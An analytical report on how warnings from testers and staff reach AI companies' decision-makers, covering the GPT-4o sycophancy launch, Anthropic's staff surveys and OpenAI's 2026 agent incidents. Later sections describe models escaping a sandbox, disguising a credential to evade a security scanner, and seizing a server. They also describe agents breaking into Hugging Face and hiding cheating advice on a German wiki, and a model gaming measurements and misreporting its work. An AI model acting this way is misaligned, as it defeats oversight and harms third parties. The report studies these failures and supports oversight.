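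Rakova's interviewees often had to express their work in terms such as clicks, new users and customers lost. Some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that relying on quantified methods gives them authority at the expense of people's experience of harm. A tester who has read strange transcripts but has no score would be at a disadvantage in a company that relies on such methods, as the engineers were the night before the Challenger launch.

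The interviews show more directly that staff face a demand for numbers than that they raise only what they can measure. Most of the interviewees kept pressing concerns they could not quantify, which is how they came to complain about the demand. People who quietly dropped such concerns would have been less likely to appear in a study of ethics workers.

### Asking for advice just before launch

In Ali's study, product teams often came to ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then senior managers had set a launch date, so a serious objection meant a scramble or a delay. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that nobody was hostile, but people told her they had no time and had to get to launch.

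Consultations at the design stage went better because a team could still change direction easily. Gabriel, another ethics worker, thought that most of the anger about late objections would disappear if teams consulted ethics staff earlier, and wondered why they didn't. Ali and colleagues suggest that companies treat ethics and product development as separate activities. They mostly interviewed ethics staff, so they had little evidence from the teams that consulted them late. Some of those teams may have been avoiding trouble, and others may have thought there was nothing to review until the model worked.

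One of the product managers Smith interviewed, called Jae, gave another reason: "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so a manager who can't ship a product can't get promoted. In the survey, 37% of respondents said a lack of incentives made it harder to use generative AI responsibly.

### When everyone thinks someone else has checked

Ethics staff told Ali's team that product managers held the power because they controlled time and money. Smith and colleagues found that product managers instead saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and that some assumed specialist teams had already dealt with the risks. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," said one product manager, Peter, who worked with so many teams that he probably couldn't have checked with them all.

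Ali's team also interviewed Siva, a director at a large technology company who did no ethics work himself. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because each team had its own standards and launches went through a review. He also said the company was well managed, so "issues like that rarely surface". Yet academics had repeatedly criticized his company and its line of business for racially biased algorithms. Siva may have been right about his own products, or his staff may have stopped telling him about problems.

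Peter and Siva probably worked at different companies, so the interviews don't prove that each side was waiting for the other at any one company.

The survey figures from product managers are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues report that 77% of respondents named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" means as a challenge, but 27% chose "none" from the same list of challenges. These add up to more than 100%, so either some respondents chose both or the table contains an error.

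About 80% of respondents said they had taken at least one step to use generative AI responsibly, most commonly protecting private data. Only 14% had done adversarial testing, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The odds of having done it were about 14 times higher among people whose company had a policy on generative AI. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 5% of people at companies without a policy had done such testing, the figure for people at companies with one would be about 42%.

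This is some evidence for written rules, but the same people reported both the rules and the testing, and a cautious company may be more likely to have both. Clear incentives were more weakly linked to several of the easier steps, which managers could take without anyone's permission.

### Leaving, and staying without objecting

The engineers in Widder's study usually resigned only as a last resort, after they had objected and managers had rejected their proposals or threatened them. Others avoided the argument by turning down a job or not applying for it. One respondent refused a contract, and the company hired someone else. In a few cases a departure seemed to stop a project, because the person leaving was hard to replace.

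Some engineers who had ethical objections to their work stayed and did it badly. One, whose employer wanted a way around spam filters, deliberately built one that worked poorly. Another pretended to have finished a task. Their managers would have seen a weak engineer or a difficult problem, and would not have learned of the ethical objection.

Money and immigration status affected who could quit. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have very little time to find another job before they must leave the country. Some engineers also found it harder to raise a concern with a boss they liked.

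Ali's study describes Dave, who left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch one day and have to become a whistleblower without protection. When someone like Dave leaves, the company loses the person most likely to notice the next problem, and the exit interview may be the only record of why they left.

The accounts of leaving need some caution because of how Widder's team recruited respondents. A few months before the survey closed, Widder (2022) wrote in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, an essay for the programming site Stack Overflow, that engineers could "vote with our feet". The essay ended with an invitation to take the survey, so some respondents had probably read a case for leaving just before they described what they had done. Their stories may be accurate, but the survey can't show how common such departures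 are. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common any of the concerns are either.

### Which findings recur

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. So many research teams heard this complaint that it is very unlikely to come from only a few unhappy workplaces. There is less evidence for the findings about individual practices.

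| Practice | Main evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on personal relationships | Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues | Recurs in two separate groups of interviewees |
| Presenting a concern as a matter of quality, law or reputation | Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues; Widder and colleagues | Recurs in all three, and Deng and colleagues found many more examples, especially appeals to regulation |
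| Raising only measurable concerns | Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues | The demand for numbers recurs, but the silence about everything else is partly a guess |
| Seeking advice just before launch | Ali and colleagues | Detailed in one study; Deng and colleagues found similar complaints in others |
| Assuming another team has approved | Smith and colleagues | Rests mainly on some of the interviews in one study |
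| Leaving, or quietly doing less | Widder and colleagues | Rests mainly on one study, plus Dave's account |

Some of these findings may be out of date. In their review, Deng and colleagues found that studies before 2023 mostly described improvised work by a few enthusiasts, while later ones more often described specialist jobs, regular testing and written procedures. Teams had also begun to consider fairness earlier in development. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Companies were also setting up oversight boards, but Deng and colleagues found that boards bringing in outside views were still rare and often lacked clear authority.

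More interviews of the same kind won't fix some of the weaknesses in this research. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three observed people at work and questioned them as they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments. Nearly all the evidence therefore depends on people's accounts of their own behavior. An ethics worker may remember being braver than they were, and a product manager may find it more comfortable to blame an unclear policy than their own wish for promotion. Ali and colleagues also told interviewees in advance that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which was honest but did not encourage accounts of things going smoothly.

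The people who agree to take part are also unusual. Many of the people Ali's team approached refused because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most restrictive employers may be missing. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that research has concentrated on "champions", who already want to lead this work, and looks at everyone else instead. Its title quotes someone making a scoping decision, perhaps without thinking of it as one. People like this probably do most of the screening, and they are less likely to volunteer for an interview about ethics.

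Researchers in Oslo surveyed a larger group of 421 developers. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. So regret isn't limited to people who answer calls for ethical concerns. But it may have come long after the decision, and the figure doesn't show how many spoke up at the time. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a doctoral project whose researchers argue that workplace culture stops engineers from acting on risks they understand. They plan a larger survey to test this.

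### What frontier companies' own staff say

Very few of these interviewees are known to have worked on the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies researchers still need to study. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff at such companies may fear breaking confidentiality agreements or getting the company into legal trouble by talking to outsiders, and may hold back if everyone gains from a launch or a rise in the company's value. It recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation from management of what employees are free to share.

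The best available evidence on whether these employees trust their reporting channels comes from a campaign group. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) complained that OpenAI was the only frontier company to have published its whistleblowing policy. The group reported in *Call on AI companies*, written for the same campaign, that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One insider felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that reporting a concern would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

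Both remarks are plausible, and the second fits the earlier finding by Milliken and colleagues that employees stay silent for many reasons besides fear of punishment. But the group didn't say how many insiders it had interviewed or how it chose them, and people who contact a whistleblowing charity are likely to have more doubts than their colleagues. The group also had a fairly good impression of at least one company's system, which it had little reason to exaggerate. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic has since moved to publish its policy. That should help with awareness, though employees may still not trust the policy.

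The group AIWI and Coventry University are running an anonymous survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels are available. The basic version takes five minutes. AIWI has promised a report but appears not to have published any results yet.

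The results will need careful reading because every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. A good system at one company could be hidden in an average with five others. To keep out impostors without asking for names, AIWI uses trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the form. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but an employee who is nervous about being identified could reasonably decide not to continue.

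## What testers noticed before a release and what decision-makers were given

The companies that build the most advanced models have published some accounts of their own launches, and a few describe what testers noticed beforehand and what the company did about it.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By that Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

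### The update that "felt" slightly off

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Math, coding, chat quality and personality, using fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | How the model comes across in conversation | Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off |
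| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Staff called their sessions "vibe checks". Some testers worried about the change in the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it.

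Yet OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's rules explicitly discouraged it. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the launch process. The warnings were scattered within one company, much as Turner found them scattered among the organizations involved in the disasters he studied.

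OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and the trial counted the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to flatter users would be expected to do well in it. The testers' impressions didn't have this weakness, but they weren't quantified.

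Testers probably find something odd about many updates that turn out to be fine, though OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens. It would therefore be unfair to expect OpenAI to withhold an update on every hunch. But OpenAI describes its choice as either launching or withholding the update, and doesn't mention the option of spending a few more days asking the testers what felt wrong. That might have helped them name the problem.

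The testers' vague doubt was not screened out, as this report defines the term, because it reached the people who decided on the launch and they accepted it. The specific risk, sycophancy, never reached them as a finding about this update. It is unclear whether they were conducting a formal review, because OpenAI doesn't identify them and acknowledges that its process for reviewing general behavior was less formal than the one for the severe risks it tracks. A personality change would not normally bring a model under the Preparedness Framework, since flattery doesn't move it closer to a capability threshold.

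Afterward, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. Until then it had mostly used tests of hallucination and deception to track progress. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launch, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

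The new rule would help the hypothetical tester, who has only an impression that a model misreports its work, because a safety lead would find it harder to say such behavior was out of scope. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide how strong an impression must be to stop a launch.

### Failures that left a record

In 2026, OpenAI handled a warning about another model differently. It paused its model for long tasks when limited use inside the company revealed failures that its tests had missed. The same model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

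The model kept looking for a way around obstacles that had made earlier models give up. During one internal evaluation, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to post a result on a public website. In another task, a security scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when it needed them. It wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

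OpenAI reports that "we" observed these failures, but doesn't say whether the employee using the model, someone reading logs or a researcher running a test noticed them first. This matters for anyone trying to copy the process, because a company can assign people to read logs but can't count on a user happening to notice a failure. OpenAI also doesn't say who ordered the pause.

OpenAI is clearer about what happened next. Its staff used the observed failures to write adversarial tests, which put a model in situations that encourage misbehavior. They found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. They also built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself.

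OpenAI tested the monitor by putting the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. In another, the model explored its user's computing resources, and tried to get into other employees', without a good reason. OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the safeguards missed, and some readers might have rated these two differently.

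The replay shows that OpenAI's staff had learned from the failures they knew about. It is weaker evidence about new failures, and OpenAI says no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. The monitor also leaves some screening to the user, who has the most interest in continuing. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can decide it was a false alarm and let the model continue.

Decision-makers probably treated the observation as evidence this time because it came with a record of specific actions. A colleague can dismiss a complaint about tone as a matter of taste, but can't dismiss a disguised credential that way. Pausing was also less disruptive because only a limited group of staff was using the model.

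### When staff opinion is the evidence

At Anthropic, employees' impressions have had much more influence. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for models that could automate AI research, partly because such models might speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. Anthropic was already surveying its staff about this capability when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

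By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. To cross it, a model would have to be able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had based its decision mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of employees. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could do such a job with current or near-future tools.

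Five of the 16 had at first chosen something other than "unlikely" when the survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic messaged the five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again.

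These details come from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR called this statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. The change from five doubtful answers to the word "none" is an unusually clear example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

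METR had more serious complaints about the questionnaire. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. The question was in a table labeled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people toward a reassuring answer. METR's randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it skeptical that people can judge such effects accurately.

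The sample was small too. Suppose Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and none had dissented, even at first. The share of all staff who disagreed could still have been as high as 17%, because a group that size would then contain no dissenters about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

Anthropic's choice to follow up with only the five is the hardest part to defend. Some of them may well have misread the question, but some of the other eleven may have too, and Anthropic could not find out without asking those eleven too. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure.

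METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of Opus 4.6 use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In case it was wrong, Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. Each report would meet the standard required above the threshold, so that Anthropic's compliance would not depend on a subjective call.

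### From 16 answers to a measured speedup

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview and published their first answers. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as they had the previous time, but it didn't hold those discussions. METR had sent its draft objections in March, though Anthropic doesn't say whether they influenced this change.

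By then Anthropic's policy had a different threshold, which the question about an entry-level job no longer matched. To reach the new threshold, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic said it decided that the model fell short mainly because of daily experience. The Responsible Scaling Officer had formed this judgment by talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic called the judgment informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

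Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes, taken from problems that staff had reported. In one, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and told a user that the run had finished. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, many of them on identical code, to try to get a favorable measurement by chance.

These are close to what the hypothetical tester saw. Anthropic did include staff reports in the system card, but in this part of it used them as evidence that the model was not good enough to replace a researcher. The same mistakes could worry someone deciding whether to trust a model's account of its own work. Anthropic assessed the danger of misaligned models in a separate document, so it may have considered these mistakes there too.

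There are good reasons to rely on staff in this way. Mythos Preview had exceeded the top human scores on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tests could no longer rule anything out. People who work with a model every day can see whether it copes with a vague, week-long assignment, which few tests measure. The GPT-4o update also showed that giving testers' impressions too little weight can do harm.

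But staff opinion needs to be checked against other evidence. On average, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that overall progress had less than doubled in speed, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than they first seemed. It acknowledged that it had mostly investigated the positive claims, which biased the result. As with the five doubtful answers in February, the follow-up focused on claims that would have raised the estimate of risk.

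Anthropic has since put more emphasis on measurement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, cited internal measures showing that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, along with consistent results from outside testers. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, includes a section that METR drafted and Anthropic could review and edit. METR (2026) based it on access to the model, a questionnaire that Anthropic answered and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

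METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research more closely. It again used employee surveys, along with about 15 interviews, but this time it could compare them with data on performance, staffing and computing power (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, which leaves considerable room for judgment about whether the pace had crossed a threshold near two.

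Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

One difference between Anthropic's private and public accounts is harder to explain that way. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two passages. Only readers of the private version knew how close the estimate was to two, though Anthropic also thought it more likely to be too high than too low.

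In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it either. He writes that such calls are ultimately "a function of vibes", but that they usually turn out well.

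### How much time testers get

Testers need time to turn an impression into evidence, and they may have less of it than they used to. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that GPT-4 had received six months of testing and that one current tester called the shorter period "reckless". Many outlets carried the story, but they relied on the same eight sources.

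When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's argument that faster releases called for automated tests has some merit. The six months spent testing a new model is a poor standard for a revision of an old one, and tests that once took weeks can now run on a computer in an afternoon. But automated tests can detect only the problems their designers anticipated, and the GPT-4o update passed its tests later that month.

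Giving the testers more time might not have changed the outcome of that launch, since they had already sensed a problem and OpenAI decided to go ahead anyway. A longer user trial might have helped, because flattery may be more pleasant on the first day than in the third week. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

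Anthropic's own system cards describe time pressure, which is stronger evidence than anonymous complaints. An outside evaluation of Mythos Preview's research ability was "severely time constrained", which limited how many experiments the model could run. Staff working "under time pressure" used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it. Anthropic warned that teams working this way might accept changes they didn't fully understand, and that a misaligned model could influence its own test results.

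Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals and thought its normal training was unlikely to produce them. The first reason is partly circular, since it relies on some tests the model had helped to repair.

Outside reviewers face the same problem. METR began its official review of the February risk report on March 6 and published the review on May 8 (METR, 2026). By then, Anthropic had already published the system card for Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had also run its next survey before the outside reviewers explained what was wrong with the survey of 16.

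### Which accounts companies publish

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o episode, three days apart. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and didn't mention the expert testers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticized it as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second account and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

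Until OpenAI followed up on its first post, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that nobody had noticed anything before launch. Employees also gave partial explanations elsewhere. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer who blamed unintended effects of the system message, the standing instructions that staff later changed. Neither the post nor the designer's explanation was necessarily false, but both left out the warning.

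The second account is believable on this point because it embarrasses OpenAI, which had little reason to invent doubts and say it had overruled them. OpenAI's statements that its repairs worked deserve more caution, at least until someone outside the company can test them.

Companies are also under much more pressure to explain a failure that people outside have already seen than one that only testers noticed. ChatGPT's users had encountered the flattery, and the long-running model had posted its result where outsiders could read it. System cards are less selective because Anthropic publishes them with its major releases whether or not anything has gone wrong, but the company still chooses how to summarize its evidence.

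A post-mortem can show how a warning was lost in more detail than most interviews can, but not how often warnings are lost. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. The testers' notes on all five, with what OpenAI decided each time, would show more about how useful their hunches are than a long account of the one update that failed.

OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' impressions is hard to check for a similar reason. If OpenAI keeps the promise and holds back an update, users never see the problem, and the company has no failure to explain.

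## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and the rules for reporting them

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. An alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and the company contacted Hugging Face a day after the alert and told the public the day after that. Other OpenAI agents had been filling a German wiki with messages since May, and the company disclosed nothing about them until outside researchers published the story in September.

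OpenAI staff handled the break-in as a security incident, which comes with a standard procedure for containing the damage and warning the people affected. But they handled the wiki as a case of misalignment, and OpenAI had no rule about who should be told about such cases.

In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

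Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The wiki dates come from a group of outside researchers that includes Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader who became an AI researcher.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal server, and others soon do the same | OpenAI |
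| May 24 | Agents first write to the German wiki | Outside researchers |
| About May 26 | A team inside OpenAI notices an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI |
| June | An agent breaches the Medicare portal | Information Age |
| June 21 | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki | Outside researchers |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue | OpenAI |
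| July 5–6 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the server, and rebuild it | OpenAI |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | OpenAI |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI receives an alert, links its agents to the attack and announces it | OpenAI |
| September 4 | The wiki episode becomes public | Outside researchers |

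### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face. The team that noticed the message board around May 26 saw agents talking to each other and getting online, the two behaviors that mattered most later. OpenAI doesn't describe any response to that observation.

On June 27, a security tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They found that the agents were exchanging messages and reaching other parts of the network through a server meant to supply software packages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

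A week later, the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable. Responders investigating on July 5 found that agents had given themselves administrator control of it. Yet the existence of the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier, and the significance of the agents' conversations "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Either news of the board never reached those leaders, or it no longer seemed important by the time it did. If the on-call staff reported anything upward in June, it may have been only their conclusion that the test could continue, which would be a clear case of uncertainty absorption.

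The on-call staff had an understandable reason for their advice. OpenAI runs ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to find out how well a model can hack, so a network scan during the test can look like a sign that the test is working. People soon learn to discount an alarm that goes off whenever models do what staff asked them to do. NASA's engineers had a similar reason to relax each time a shuttle returned with familiar damage.

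The June decision is one of the cases in which someone escalates a concern and someone else rules that it falls below a threshold. The person who ruled was on call and was deciding whether to stop one test. Nobody had asked them to judge whether OpenAI's models had started to cooperate against its rules, which is closer to a question for the Safety Advisory Group. That group appears in OpenAI's account only afterward, as part of the governance process that reviewed the investigation and repairs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

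The July 5 discovery shows that labeling an incident as a security matter can also hide part of the problem. Responders asked how the agents had got in, which is the right question after a break-in. They withdrew a shared password, blocked the weak points they had found and told the server software's maker about the flaw on July 6. Tests resumed the next day, and agents were back on the internet in the first minutes of July 8, according to the report's timestamps.

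The repairs had addressed one route but had not changed the agents' behavior. When OpenAI later reviewed the records of one of the training runs behind the main model involved, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during training. A researcher who had treated the message board as misalignment in May might have looked for such an increase, but might also have saved the finding for a paper and left the server open. Staff needed to both study the behavior and secure the server, but OpenAI's categories encouraged them to choose one.

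### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which twice invited them back to fill gaps in what they had seen. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

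The researchers had more access than outsiders usually get, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope, which covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The researchers could explain in detail why agents joined the attack, but they did not address why a person let the June test continue, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision.

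METR disclosed that it took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its text noted otherwise. It stood by those conclusions, but acknowledged that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its judgment calls on drafting and redaction.

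METR has since argued for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had taught the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. An investigator who wanted to know why the warnings failed would also need the on-call notes from June 27 and a list of the people who read them.

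### What OpenAI has confirmed about the wiki

The wiki, called DseWiki, was a German site for programmers that anyone could edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents then used it to swap advice on how to cheat at their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, while later news reports put the number of posts at 17,000 or 18,000.

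On September 5, the day after the researchers published, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible and acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. This confirms the researchers' main inference but does not verify every edit, and much of the detail is still their reconstruction. They inferred that the editors were AI agents because the editors worked quickly and were interested in the kind of technical puzzles that companies use in training and testing. About half of the editors had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

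It is harder to say when OpenAI knew. The researchers found repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees and dated the first visit from an address linked to the company to June 21. A visit shows only that someone or something opened a page, not that the visitor understood it or told a manager. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before September 4 and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. If both accounts are right, somebody at OpenAI may have seen the wiki well before the officials heard about it, which is roughly what happened with the message board.

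Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. A spokesperson replied that claims that the legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident are false". This doesn't directly address the sources' claim that legal advisers and others resisted a wider inquiry. The sources were anonymous, and some may have lost an argument about priorities. A company in the middle of a major security response could also have good reasons to postpone a second investigation.

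The spokesperson added that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That seems fair, but OpenAI had no other report that could have included it.

Volunteers have since looked for more sites. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had identified several where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers often could not tell which company's agents had written them. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

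### A research question or a security incident

OpenAI said in a September 5 post that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company saw the wiki incident as similar to other misalignment it had already written about, while Hugging Face had gone through a traditional security response. In the same post, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

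A researcher studying a property of a model wants to know how often the behavior occurs and what causes it. One example is much like another, and the researcher can wait to report the results until they are reliable. Someone handling an incident has to find out whom it affected and what those people need to know today. A researcher would see the German wiki as one more example of agents communicating when they shouldn't, but the moderator, who began deleting the pages in June, saw a site that strangers had taken over.

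Once OpenAI had linked its agents to the incident at Hugging Face, the security procedure moved quickly. Staff stopped the ExploitGym tests, shared their findings and brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Teams reported regularly to executives. OpenAI announced the incident two days after the alert. By contrast, 75 days passed between the June 21 visit to the wiki and the researchers' report.

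This comparison makes the security procedure look better than it is, though. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on July 16 and was looking for the culprit. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. Nobody was investigating the wiki. The harm was also much greater at Hugging Face, and a company might reasonably disclose a break-in faster than unwanted posts.

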